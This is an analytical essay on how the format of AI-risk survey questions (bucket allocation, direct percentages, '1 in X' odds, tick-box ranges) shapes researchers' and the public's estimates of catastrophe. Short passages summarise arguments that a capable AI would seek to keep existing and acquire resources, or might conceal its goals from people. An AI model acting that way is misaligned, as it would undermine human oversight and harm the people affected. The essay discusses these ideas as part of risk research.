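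In a blog post about the results, AI Impacts concluded that "high hopes and dire concerns are usually found together". That is a generous reading, since only 48 percent of net optimists gave the worst bucket at least 5 percent. Those optimists make up about 33 percent of all respondents, while 58 percent of all respondents gave the bucket that much. The other 25 points must come from the 32 percent who were not net optimists, which means about 78 percent of that group did so. Serious concern is therefore common among net optimists but much more common among other respondents.

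These figures are also weak evidence of U-shaped answers, because the thresholds are so low. Someone who answers 10, 50, 25, 10 and 5 percent, from the best bucket to the worst, is a net optimist who gives both extremes more than zero and the worst bucket 5 percent, but who puts half the probability on a moderately good outcome.

Partition dependence could also produce such answers, because people drawn toward equal shares put a few percent even in buckets they consider impossible. Some people who appear both hopeful and fearful may just have been reluctant to leave a bucket empty.

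Grace's post charts every individual answer from 2022 but doesn't count how many are U-shaped, and the published percentages for 2023 only set an upper limit on the share that are. In their preprint's discussion of the allocation question, Grace and colleagues report that one in ten respondents put at least a 25 percent chance on outcomes in the range of human extinction. If that figure refers to the worst bucket, at most about 10 percent of respondents can have put a quarter or more of their probability at each end. If an answer needs only 10 percent at the bad end to count as U-shaped, the limit is 38 percent. The lower limit is zero, because the published figures would be possible even if no answer were U-shaped.

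Anyone could count the U-shaped answers in the public data. They are harder to spot when all the answers are sorted by optimism, as in AI Impacts' published charts. If the buckets are scored from +2 for the best to −2 for the worst, an answer of 50, 0, 0, 0 and 50 averages zero. An answer that puts everything in the neutral bucket also averages zero, so the two would be next to each other in the chart. According to the preprint, respondents' views are too complex for a single axis from pessimism to optimism.

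Some groups of respondents seem more inclined toward extremes. Grace and colleagues found that women generally expected less extreme outcomes in both directions. People who had thought more about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave the best bucket a median of 15 percent, compared with 10 percent among those who had thought less, but both groups gave the worst bucket, "extremely bad", a median of 5 percent. In another table in the same appendix, 71 percent of people who had thought a lot gave "extremely bad" more than 10 percent. That cannot be true of a group with a median of 5 percent, so unless the two tables divide respondents differently, one of them contains an error.

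### How the buckets can create the shape

The best and worst buckets are open-ended. "On balance good" stops where "extremely good" begins, but "extremely good" has no upper limit. If respondents draw the line for "extremely" close to the middle, the end buckets cover most of the possibilities, and even respondents who think moderate outcomes are most likely will give U-shaped answers.

Suppose someone's beliefs about how good the future will be follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The probability in each of the five buckets then depends on where the person places the four boundaries.

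| Boundaries | Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.2 and ±0.5 | 31% | 11% | 16% | 11% | 31% |
| ±0.5 and ±1.5 | 7% | 24% | 38% | 24% | 7% |

Both rows describe the same belief. The person in the first row uses "extremely" for anything more than half a standard deviation from the middle, while the person in the second uses it only beyond one and a half standard deviations. Inflation forecasts also change depending on where the numerical boundaries are, but everyone can see those boundaries. Here each respondent chooses the boundaries, and the survey doesn't record them.

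A bell curve can produce any set of five percentages above zero if the boundaries between buckets are in the right places. It reproduces the ESPAI means for 2023 with boundaries at −1.34, −0.61, −0.05 and 0.74 standard deviations from the mean. For the general AI conferences, the boundaries would be −0.71, −0.37, −0.06 and 0.59. So the conference respondents may have expected much the same future as the ESPAI respondents but been more willing to call it extremely bad. This explanation is less likely, though still possible, because their last bucket had a sterner label, "existential catastrophe", which should have made them less willing to use it.

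Conversely, a person can expect two sharply different futures and still leave the end buckets almost empty. For example, someone might be sure that HLMI will make a clear but not extreme difference to humanity, for better or worse. If this belief has two narrow peaks, at +1 and −1, each with a standard deviation of 0.3, then buckets with boundaries at ±0.5 and ±1.5 get 2, 45, 5, 45 and 2 percent.

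A direct question helps here because it names the event instead of leaving respondents to decide what counts as extreme. The person with boundaries at ±0.2 and ±0.5 puts 31 percent in the worst bucket, but if extinction or permanent disempowerment corresponds to anything below −2, their direct answer should be only about 2 percent. If a respondent's U shape reflects a real expectation of catastrophe, the two answers should be close. Across all ESPAI respondents, the direct answers were at least as high as those for the worst bucket, so wide end buckets cannot be the main feature of that data. They could still explain some individuals' U-shaped answers.

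### The case for extremes

The argument that advanced AI leads to extreme outcomes is based on how powerful it could become. Müller and Bostrom quote Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek, who wrote in 2014 that creating AI "would be the biggest event in human history" and might also be the last. In one scenario Müller and Bostrom describe, people build a machine about as capable as themselves, that machine builds a more capable one, and so on, until some system far exceeds human abilities in nearly every field. Such a system could cure diseases and end poverty if it pursued the right goals, or do damage on the same scale if it pursued the wrong ones.

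ESPAI gave its respondents an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell for why slightly wrong goals would lead to a terrible outcome rather than a slightly worse one. According to Russell, a system that optimizes a goal depending on only some of the variables will often push the others to extreme values. Suppose a planner must divide 100 units of land between factories and forests. If its goal is to make the product of the two areas as large as possible, it gives each of them 50 units. If its goal depends only on factory output, it gives all 100 units to the factories and leaves no forest.

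The forests disappear because they compete with the factories for land. A system has no reason to disturb things that neither help nor hinder its goal. But Russell's other premise is that any sufficiently capable system will try to keep existing and acquire resources, whatever its task. If that is right, nearly everything people care about competes with the system's goal for some resource. A flawed goal may do only limited damage if the premise is wrong, or if people can restrict what a system may use.

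The answer also depends on the respondent's time horizon. The allocation question asks about the impact "in the long run", and some outcomes are permanent. Suppose each century brings a 1 percent chance of extinction and a 1 percent chance of a wonderful state that lasts forever. After one century, only 2 percent of the probability is at the ends. After a hundred centuries, the ends hold 87 percent, because the chance of avoiding both outcomes for that long is 0.98 to the power of 100, or about 13 percent. A respondent who thinks in millennia could coherently give a U-shaped answer, while a colleague with the same beliefs about each century but a shorter horizon would put nearly all the probability in the middle buckets.

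AI researchers take these arguments seriously, though many are not convinced. In 2023, 54 percent of those asked considered Russell's problem very important or among the most important in the field. But only 29 percent thought the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which technological progress becomes more than ten times as fast within five years, was likely to be broadly correct, and 47 percent thought this unlikely. Respondents were more open to a slower version. Assuming that high-level machine intelligence exists, their median probability of a dramatic acceleration, for example tenfold, was 20 percent within two years of its arrival and 80 percent within thirty.

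Müller and Bostrom asked groups of respondents how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within thirty years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Comparing the groups gives a rough check on whether belief in very powerful AI goes with belief in extreme outcomes.

| Group | Median for far superhuman machines within 30 years | Mean for both end buckets |
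|---|---|---|
| General AI conferences | 90% | 52% |
| Philosophy of AI conference | 60% | 35% |
| Greek AI association | 55% | 37% |
| Most cited authors | 50% | 28% |

The pattern fits the argument, but it is weak evidence because it comes from four groups that differ in many other ways. ESPAI's individual answers would allow a better test, since a few hundred respondents in each round answered both the allocation question and a similar question about far superhuman machines.

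### The case for something in between

Most of the probability in ESPAI lies in the three middle buckets, which received an average of 68 percent in 2023. The two ends received the other 32 percent, while the median probability that technology would advance dramatically faster was 80 percent. Someone who held both views would have to give at least 48 percent (80 minus 32) to a world with dramatically faster progress but no extreme overall result. These views are consistent, because faster progress can bring both large benefits and large harms, and the outcome question is only about their balance.

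HLMI might affect humanity in many ways, some good and some bad. Suppose there are sixteen independent effects of equal size, each as likely to be good as bad. The chance that at least fourteen of them point in the same direction is about 0.4 percent. The more independent effects there are, the more they tend to cancel out. But if a single factor decides all sixteen, such as whether people keep control of the most capable systems, they will all point in the same direction, and the only possible outcomes are the two extremes.

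Much of the disagreement about extremes is over whether AI's effects will come from many separate developments or from one decisive event. The respondents' concerns fit the first picture fairly well. For each of eleven quite different scenarios, from fake videos to people losing meaning in their lives, at least 30 percent saw reason for substantial or extreme concern. Someone who expects one decisive event would have little reason to worry about most of these. However, the question covered the next thirty years, and a decisive event could still come later.

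People can also correct mistakes as they go. A harmful system at one company may prompt new rules before others deploy anything similar, and physical work such as building power stations takes time however well machines plan it. These delays give institutions time to adapt. They help less against a system that conceals its goals or a mistake that nobody can reverse, which are the cases that worry people who expect extreme outcomes.

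A neutral outcome is harder to defend than a moderately good or bad one, because it is difficult to imagine machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people without humanity ending up much better or worse off. Yet the neutral bucket received a mean of 21 percent and a median of 20 percent, about what an equal split across the buckets would give it. Some respondents may have expected gains and losses to balance, while others may have chosen the middle because they didn't know. If many did the latter, the averages understate how much probability researchers would place toward the ends after more thought.

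### What extreme beliefs do to the two formats

A pull toward equal shares raises the answer in both formats for a person who believes that catastrophe is unlikely. For someone with a U-shaped belief, it can lower the bucket answer and raise the direct one. A pull of 0.24 would explain the gap between the 2023 means. With that pull, someone who believes the worst outcome has a 41 percent chance would give the worst bucket 0.24 × 20 + 0.76 × 41, or 36 percent. Their direct answer would be 0.24 × 50 + 0.76 × 41, or 43 percent. Lowering everyone's bucket answer to correct for the pull may be reasonable for the average respondent, but it would move this person's answer further from their belief.

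The plain list of buckets may also discourage U-shaped answers, because large numbers at both ends with small ones between them can look like a mistake or a refusal to choose a side. Every ESPAI round has used the same list without sample answers, so the results don't show whether more people would give U-shaped answers if told these were acceptable.

A randomized experiment could test whether the shape of a sample answer affects how respondents fill in the buckets. One group would first see a U-shaped sample, another would see one with a peak in the middle, and a third would see none. Both samples should put the same percentage in the worst bucket, because respondents might copy the number they see there. If the peaked sample used 15, 20, 30, 20 and 15 percent, the U-shaped one would also need 15 percent in the worst bucket. It would then need more than 35 percent in the best bucket, which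 would look very optimistic. Drawings without numbers would avoid this problem.

All three groups would then answer the direct question. If the drawings changed the bucket answers but not the direct answers, then how people divided the 100 percent would depend partly on what they thought they were expected to answer. If both changed, either the drawings altered people's beliefs or people based their direct answers on their bucket answers. With 900 people in each group and the spread of answers seen in 2023, the standard error of the difference between two groups' mean direct answers would be about 1.1 points, so the survey could detect a 3-point difference fairly reliably.

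Surveys could also ask about extremes in two steps. Respondents would first say how likely the impact is to be extreme in either direction, then how likely an extreme impact is to be bad. Someone who answers 60 and 40 percent gives "extremely bad" a 24 percent probability (0.6 × 0.4). The two answers separate a belief in high stakes from pessimism, which a single probability of extinction cannot do. The format would still affect the answers, however. A person who knew nothing and answered 50 percent to both questions would give "extremely bad" 25 percent, compared with 20 percent if they divided 100 percent equally across five buckets and 50 percent if they were asked for the probability directly.

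## Percentages, odds and comparison risks

Both ESPAI formats ask for percentages. If people handle percentages badly for very unlikely events, both sets of answers could be far too high and still agree with each other. The largest known format effect on estimates of human extinction suggests that many people outside the field have this problem.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events over the next year or two. For comparison, Karger and colleagues surveyed 912 college graduates from the general public.

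These graduates first answered in percentages. The institute later showed the same people ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). This time they answered by filling in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

| Median answer | Extinction by 2100, any cause | Extinction by 2100, caused by AI |
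|---|---|---|
| Public, percentages | 5% | 2% |
| Public, "1 in X" after examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.38% |
| Experts | 6% | 3% |

The public's median fell by a factor of 750,000 for extinction from any cause and 600,000 for extinction caused by AI. Months of debate in the tournament, with cash prizes for useful arguments, only halved the AI experts' median, from 6 to 3 percent. These figures come from an interview with Ezra Karger, the institute's research director (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*).

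The public's view of how AI compares with other dangers hardly changed. The median for AI was 40 percent of the median for all causes in the first survey and 50 percent in the second. People may have a fairly stable sense of which risks are larger but little idea what number to give any of them.

The drop in the median from 5 percent to 1 in 15 million doesn't show that a typical person's answer fell that far. Suppose 45 percent of the group first answered below 5 percent, and all of them later gave a tiny number. Only another 5 percent of the group would have to do the same for the median to become tiny, even if everyone else kept their original answer. The individual answers would show how many people who started at 5 percent or more ended up below one in a million.

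### Two changes at once

The follow-up changed the form of the answer and added a list of rare events, and either could have caused the drop. People were also answering for the second time, so some may have taken the list as a hint that their first answers were too high.

The "1 in X" form makes tiny probabilities easy to write: 1 in 15 million is 0.0000067 percent, and each zero added to X divides the probability by ten. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends considering frequencies, such as 5 in every 10,000 people, for probabilities below 1 percent, because percentages would need decimals. The "1 in X" form also rules out an answer of exactly zero, so someone who would have typed 0 percent has to choose a large X instead.

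Some people misread the "1 in X" format and take 1 in 700 to be more likely than 1 in 500, because 700 is the bigger number. A respondent who makes this mistake would enter a large X to express a high risk. This could have contributed to the drop, though it is unlikely that enough people made the mistake to explain all of it.

The list of examples might teach people what small probabilities mean, since Karger suspects that many don't know the difference between 2 percent and 1 in 300,000. Or it might cause anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to stay close to a number the person has just seen. Karger says that the institute later asked the public again with a list that left out the rarest events, and several people chose the lowest number that remained. They may have meant only that extinction was less likely than anything on the list, in which case the list shaped their answers more than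 their beliefs did.

In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, readers disagreed about the cause. One thought the rare examples mattered more than the odds and offered a small bet on it. Another expected the effect to persist with minimal examples, because people mostly see odds used for lotteries and percentages for things like elections.

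The first of these readers proposed a replication in which one group sees rare events expressed as percentages, and another sees odds for common events, such as a die landing on five. That would settle the matter if a single change caused the whole drop. Adding the two remaining combinations would also show whether the changes reinforce each other. With random assignment to four groups, the two simplest explanations predict these medians for extinction from any cause:

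| Form of answer and examples | If the odds form caused the drop | If the rare examples caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages, common events | 5% | 5% |
| Percentages, rare events | 5% | 0.0000067% |
| "1 in X", common events | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 20 |
| "1 in X", rare events | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 15 million |

If only the last group gave tiny answers, that would mean the drop requires both changes together. The experiment wouldn't have to be large, because the observed drop was almost six orders of magnitude. Even if the answers within each group had a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude (a factor of 1,000), 200 people per group would give a standard error of 0.3 orders of magnitude for the difference between two groups.

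### Are the lower answers better?

A 1 in 15 million chance of extinction by 2100 is hard to believe as a literal estimate. If the risk stayed the same in every later 78-year period, humanity would last more than a billion years on average, several times as long as mammals have existed. People who considered this would probably want to raise their answer, even if they thought AI was harmless.

We can't use the outcome to judge which answers were better until 2100, and past accuracy is little help either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no correlation between how well the tournament's participants predicted short-run events and how likely they thought an existential catastrophe was.

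Rare events with known frequencies offer a better test. In the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that a person in the United States dies from a bee or wasp sting. Her first guess was below one in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning was around 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The correct figure was about 1 in 50,000. The comparison raised her estimate, so examples of rare events don't always lower estimates, but one improved guess doesn't show that such examples usually help.

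### Would experts' answers fall too?

One commenter on the institute's announcement argued that people who see percentages anchor to the range from 1 to 99, and asked whether this alone explained experts' high estimates of AI risk. The commenter suggested that the widely quoted figure might have been 1 in 50,000 if the question had been different.

An institute employee, replying in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants because most of the experts had already formed a view and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities than the public. The commenter agreed but pointed out that a smaller effect could still be enormous. If the AI experts' median of 3 percent fell by a factor of 10,000 instead of 600,000, it would be about 1 in 330,000. Karger said that as of September 2024 the institute had not tried the odds question on experts or superforecasters.

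Many experts already give probabilities below 1 percent, which is the strongest reason to doubt that asking for percentages limits them to answers between 1 and 99. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, converted 163 tournament forecasts of AI extinction by 2100 into annual risks. Converted back into totals, and leaving out answers of exactly zero, the middle 90 percent of forecasts ranged from about 1 in a million to 37 percent. The lowest was about 1 in 100 billion, and the highest was 92 percent. The superforecasters' forecasts alone spanned about eleven orders of magnitude. Six superforecasters and one other participant answered exactly zero, and Grilo supposes they meant an astronomically low risk.

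AI experts can also use small percentages. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's estimate as 0.08 percent by 2030 if AI progresses slowly. But these panelists make forecasts regularly, and the tournament's participants spent months on their answers. ESPAI's respondents spend about a quarter of an hour on the whole survey, so they may answer more like the public.

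In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace defends the ESPAI figures by arguing that someone whose real guess is 0.0001 percent, but who feels obliged to enter a whole number, would naturally write 0 or 1 and would be unlikely to write 5.

This is convincing for people who have a definite small number in mind. Others may only feel that catastrophe is unlikely and look for a percentage that sounds low. Karger's example is Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. In his paraphrase of a podcast interview, Khan said she had to be an optimist about AI causing human extinction, then put the chance at "maybe like 15%". She may never have had a smaller number in mind, and she wasn't rounding 0.0001 percent up to 15.

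Grace accepts that many answers of 0 and 1 percent may stand for tiny fractions, but says this doesn't matter for the median. That is true, but the margin isn't very wide. In 2023, 42 percent of respondents gave the worst bucket less than 5 percent. If all of them meant practically zero, the median would also fall to practically zero once another 8 percent of respondents meant the same, which is two in five of those who answered at least 5 but less than 10 percent. It would be surprising if so many highly numerate people confused 5 percent with almost nothing, but the public survey is a reason to check.

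Grace also argues from the rest of the distribution. If respondents who answered 5 percent meant less than 1 percent, it is unclear what the many who gave answers like 10 or 50 percent meant. She would find it strange if the true distribution had plenty of answers above 10 percent but few around 5.

This would be less strange if some respondents were worried and meant what they wrote, while others were unworried and picked a number that sounded small. Half of the public also gave extinction 5 percent or more at first, yet their median still fell sharply. The argument is much stronger for the mean. Most of the direct question's mean comes from answers of 10 percent or more, so it would barely change even if every smaller answer really meant zero. Dismissing the mean would therefore require an explanation for the high answers.

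Grace also argues that people who have thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines should have come across examples of unlikely events. If such examples permanently lowered people's estimates, this group should give lower answers than others, but its answers are similar or somewhat higher.

This is weaker evidence, because worry about AI can be the reason someone thinks about it. A researcher can also read about AI for years without comparing its risks with the risk from lightning. Practice with probabilities may matter more than time spent on the subject. Superforecasters have that practice, and their median probability for extinction from any cause was a sixth of the experts'. The gap was only about twofold for a catastrophe that kills at least 10 percent of humanity, where the superforecasters' median was 9 percent and the experts' was 20 percent. Experts may be less used to giving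 very low probabilities to rarer events, but they may also know of dangers that superforecasters underrate.

Grace notes that the odds effect has appeared only once, to her knowledge, and that whether the lower answers are more reliable is a separate question. Both points are fair, and the implied billion-year lifespan supports the second. But even if the low answers are unreliable, the high answers may be unreliable too.

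ESPAI could test this by asking a random half of respondents for a percentage and the other half for "1 in X", with no examples for either group. If Grace is right, the median in the odds group should be close to 1 in 20. An easier check would be to show each respondent their answer in the other format, such as "You answered 5 percent, which is 1 in 20", and let them change it. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* recommends giving readers more than one format for a similar reason.

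### Rounding to 5, 10 and 50

Even people who understand small probabilities rarely give an answer like 4.3 percent. Suppose respondents use only 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent, and choose the one closest to their belief by ratio. Then everyone who puts the risk between about 3.2 and 7.1 percent answers 5 percent.

Rounding of this kind keeps people's answers in the same order, so the median of the rounded answers is the median belief after rounding. A reported median of 5 percent could therefore reflect a median belief of anywhere from about 3 to 7 percent, but rounding alone could not turn a median belief of 0.0001 percent into 5 percent.

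Writing "50" to mean "I don't know", unlike ordinary rounding, can move someone from below the median to above it.

Rounding can also hide differences between groups. One group's median belief could be 3.5 percent and another's 7, and both would report 5. When many answers are identical, the median's confidence interval can be very narrow or even a single number, which makes the result look more precise than people's beliefs are.

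In the institute's 2026 panel, the median expert gave an AI catastrophe by 2100 a 2 percent chance if AI progresses slowly and a 10 percent chance if it progresses rapidly, which the institute describes as a roughly fivefold increase. If experts round in the way described above, 2 percent could mean anything from 1.4 to 3.2 percent and 10 percent anything from 7.1 to 14.1 percent, so the increase could be anything from about twofold to tenfold.

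Requiring the buckets to total 100 percent makes rounding even more tempting in the allocation format. Someone who wants to put 0.0001 percent in the worst bucket has to make the other four add up to 99.9999, so most people would probably write 0 or 1. In the direct format, they can type 0.0001.

### Ranges to tick

Some surveys ask respondents to choose from ranges, which rounds their answers in advance. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) put ESPAI's plain direct question to people at a Harvard book talk in March 2026 and told them to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded". Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the talk and argued that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Audience members chose one of seven ranges before the event and again afterward, and Kestin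 and Soares could match 89 people across both surveys. To calculate means, they counted each answer as the midpoint of its range.

| Range | Label | Counted as |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | Very unlikely or impossible | 2.5% |
| 5–20% | Unlikely | 12.5% |
| 20–40% | Possible but unlikely | 30% |
| 40–60% | Roughly a coin flip | 50% |
| 60–80% | More likely than not | 70% |
| 80–95% | Very likely | 87.5% |
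| Above 95% | Near certain | 97.5% |

Before the talk, the median answer was in the "coin flip" range and the mean was 50.5 percent, compared with a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent in ESPAI. Afterward, the median was in the 60–80 percent range and the mean was 56.9 percent.

If people had ticked ranges at random, the mean would have been 50 percent, the median would have been in the "coin flip" range, and 57 percent of people would have chosen 40 percent or higher. The actual share before the talk was also 57 percent. The answers weren't random, since 61 percent of people ticked the same range both times, compared with the 14 percent expected by chance. But the match shows that an audience with strong and varied opinions can produce the same figures as one with no opinions.

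The ranges also can't show very low estimates. A person who thinks the risk is 1 in 30 million ticks the same box as someone who thinks it is 4 percent, and both count as 2.5 percent. Someone who would have written 5 percent falls in the next range and counts as 12.5 percent. Since 5 percent was the median answer in ESPAI, the median would have been 12.5 percent if its respondents had reported the same beliefs using these boxes.

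Kestin and Soares list several possible reasons for the difference from ESPAI, including the ranges, the added assumption, AI progress since 2023 and an audience that had chosen to attend such a talk. The audience is probably the most important. The midpoints alone can't explain such a large gap between the two means, though the labels and the position of the middle box may also have led people to choose higher ranges.

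The results give some support to the view that the answers of people who know the subject are harder to change. Among those who had heard only a little about the arguments before, 60 percent gave a higher answer after the talk and nobody gave a lower one. None of the ten self-described experts gave a higher answer, and two gave a lower one. But the event tested how people respond to arguments, and someone who isn't persuaded by a talk might still be influenced by the format of a question.

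Barbara Mellers, a psychologist who studies forecasting, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that scales with too few categories make geopolitical forecasts less accurate, especially those of the best forecasters. Her co-author Jeffrey Friedman added that precision helped especially with very rare events, such as mass atrocities. A scale whose lowest range is "under 5%" puts a 4% chance and a 0.1% chance in the same category.

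### Asking about very small probabilities

Narrower ranges at the low end would help, but they could also suggest that low answers are normal. *The Improbability Scale* proposes a measure that avoids both long decimals and large denominators:

IS = −log₁₀(p)

Here p is the probability, and each additional point means an event is ten times less likely. A 5 percent chance scores 1.3, being dealt a royal flush in poker scores 5.8, and the public's estimate of 1 in 15 million scores 7.2. Familiar events mostly fall between 0 and 10, so people could learn a few of them as landmarks. But on a survey scale from 0 to 10, the midpoint of 5 would mean 1 in 100,000, so respondents who choose the middle when they are unsure would give a tiny probability instead of 50 percent.

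Stan Pinsent, commenting on Morris's post, suggested having people first choose an order of magnitude, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then narrow it down. He also suggested checking people's answers against each other. Someone who gives extinction from any biological cause 1 percent and extinction from a natural pandemic 0.8 percent would be told that natural pandemics make up 80 percent of their biological risk, and asked whether they meant that. This check uses comparisons between risks, which the public seemed to handle better than absolute numbers.

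People may also picture a less extreme event than the one in the question. Grilo noted in the same discussion that the tournament counted humanity as extinct only if its population fell to around 5,000, a loss of 99.99994 percent. He guessed that many forecasters were thinking of losses between 99 and 99.99 percent. Asking about several levels of loss in turn would make the difference obvious.

The institute promised in September 2023 to work on such methods. According to Morris, people usually ignore very unlikely events but give them too much weight when asked about them, so asking the question can raise the estimate. The institute planned to test whether top forecasters could judge tiny probabilities without contradicting themselves, and how accurate they were in simulated worlds where the right answer is known. It was also trying out comparisons, such as asking whether a risk is higher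 or lower than the risk of a lightning strike.

A year later, Karger described a large experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, on questions with known answers. He said some ways of asking were producing more accurate forecasts of unlikely events, but the team had data from only a few hundred people and he wasn't sure the result would hold. The Forecasting Research Institute doesn't appear to have published the findings. Its forum posts from July to November 2025 were about biosecurity, language models as forecasters, the accuracy of the tournament's short-run predictions and the launch of its expert panel.

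In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) argues that policymakers need not limit themselves to asking experts for the probability of catastrophe, and recommends other tools for handling uncertainty. But how much to spend on preventing a disaster still depends on roughly how likely it is. A 5 percent risk and a 1 in 15 million risk call for very different budgets, so it would be worth testing whether a change in question format can shift AI researchers' estimates by that much.

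## What the survey figures can be taken to show

AI Impacts concludes from its surveys that the median researcher gives at least a 5 percent chance to human extinction or something similar from advanced AI, and that this result holds across different wordings. The argument has four parts:

- AI Impacts assigned respondents at random to one of three versions of the direct question, so each version reached an unbiased sample of them.
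- Nearly everyone also answered the allocation question, which has a different form.
- In 2023 the medians were 5 percent for the worst bucket and 5, 5 and 10 percent for the three direct questions.
- Anyone who gives 5 percent to a catastrophe within 100 years, or to one with a particular cause, must give at least 5 percent to a catastrophe from AI at any time and from any cause.

### Testing the argument

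Random assignment makes the three groups comparable, but the respondents may not be typical of the field, since 85 percent of the researchers contacted didn't take part. In 2023, 58 percent of respondents gave the worst bucket at least 5 percent. If such researchers were 1.4 times as likely to respond as everyone else (17.5 against 12.5 percent, for example), they would make up only about half of the field. If the difference were slightly larger, the median for the whole field would be below 5 percent.

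Several facts give reason to doubt that respondents differed so much from non-respondents. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. The median was also 5 percent among researchers who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and who therefore had no obvious reason to seek out such a survey. In 2024, AI Impacts let people who declined say why, and 2 of the 12 who replied wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research. Grace thinks it unlikely that opinions of this kind explain as many as 10 percent of refusals. Even if they did, and everyone who refused for that reason would have given the worst bucket less than 5 percent, 53 percent of the field would still give it 5 percent or more. This assumes that the other non-respondents resembled the respondents.

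People who started the survey but didn't finish it matter less. AI Impacts considers a worst case in which the least worried 5 percent left early and the least worried 5 percent of the rest skipped the direct question. The true median would then be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is 5 percent, the same as the reported median.

Nearly everyone answered both formats, which limits the comparison because the second answer may simply repeat the first. Earlier questions could also have influenced the bucket answers. A random half of the respondents rated everyday risks from AI, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey first mentioned extinction. Comparing the two halves in the public data would show whether rating those risks first changes the bucket answers. With about 1,350 people in each half, a 3-point difference in the means should be detectable.

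Agreement among the medians is also weaker evidence than it looks, because when people round their answers, quite different sets of answers can have the same median. The four means ranged from 9 to 19.4 percent.

The last step in the argument is valid for anyone whose answers are coherent. It relies on the rule that a specific event cannot be more probable than the general event that includes it. But respondents as a group broke this rule, because they gave catastrophe through loss of control a higher average probability than catastrophe from AI advances in general. AI Impacts does not need this step, however, because it also asked about the general event, and the median answer was also 5 percent.

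More seriously, all four questions ask for a percentage, so comparing them can't reveal an error they share. The general public's estimates fell sharply when people saw examples of rare events and answered in odds, but AI Impacts hasn't tried this on its own respondents. Its data therefore support the narrower claim that at least half of the researchers who respond will write 5 or more when asked for a percentage.

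### Answers made up on the spot

Some critics doubt that these numbers express anything the respondents believed beforehand. A commenter on *four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a probability of AI catastrophe would not represent most machine learning researchers' state of mind well. They will give a number when surveyed, but the commenter thinks it means very little.

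The median among people who had thought little about the subject fits this view. Reassuringly, highly worried people aren't responsible for the 5 percent. But when respondents were asked how much they had thought about the subject, the lowest option included the example "I can't remember thinking about this", and people who chose it had probably never estimated the risk before.

ESPAI's timing questions provide stronger evidence. Randomly assigned groups gave either dates for fixed probabilities or probabilities for fixed dates. Grace and colleagues also asked separately about machines that can do every task and machines that can do every occupation.

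| What machines can do better and more cheaply than people | Form of the question | Years until a 50 percent chance, from 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Every task (HLMI) | Fixed probabilities | 17 |
| Every task (HLMI) | Fixed dates | 34 |
| Every task (HLMI) | Both combined | 24 (2047) |
| Every occupation | Both combined | 93 (2116) |

The gap between the task and occupation forecasts is the stranger of the two. An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people (HLMI), they should be able to do every occupation too. Coherent respondents would expect all occupations to be automated no later than HLMI. But in the 2023 survey, the forecast for occupations was 69 years later than the forecast for HLMI, and the gap was more than 60 years in 2016 and 2022 as well.

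The exact size of the gap is uncertain. As Adamczewski explains, producing a single forecast requires fitting a curve to each person's answers and then combining the curves, and both steps involve judgment. The 2116 date also relies on extrapolation, because it is far later than any date in the fixed-date version of the question. But the dates for a 10 percent chance, 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations, need no such extrapolation and differ in the same direction.

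Grace and colleagues don't know the cause. They point out that only the question on tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some people may also have thought of physical work only when the question mentioned occupations, or have estimated when employers would adopt the machines rather than when the machines would be possible. The two questions also had different lead-ins. Before forecasting the automation of all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation that they thought would be among the last to go. Thinking of the hardest case first may have led them to give a later date.

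People with a settled view of when machines will overtake them should give similar dates in all these versions. The results suggest that many respondents worked out an answer when they saw the question, using whatever it brought to mind. That doesn't make the answers arbitrary. Someone asked how often they ate out last year also works it out on the spot, and the wording may affect the result, but a person who eats out every week will still give a higher number than one who never does.

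The timing answers do contain information of this kind. Between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT and its competitors appeared, the combined forecast for HLMI fell from 37 years to 24. Even the question version that produced the later forecast in 2023 gave 34 years, which is still below the combined figure for 2022. Grace and colleagues also tried a third method, asking respondents how much of the way to human-level performance their own area of AI had come since they started working in it. Extrapolating from the answers gave a median of 19 years, fairly close to the 24 years for HLMI.

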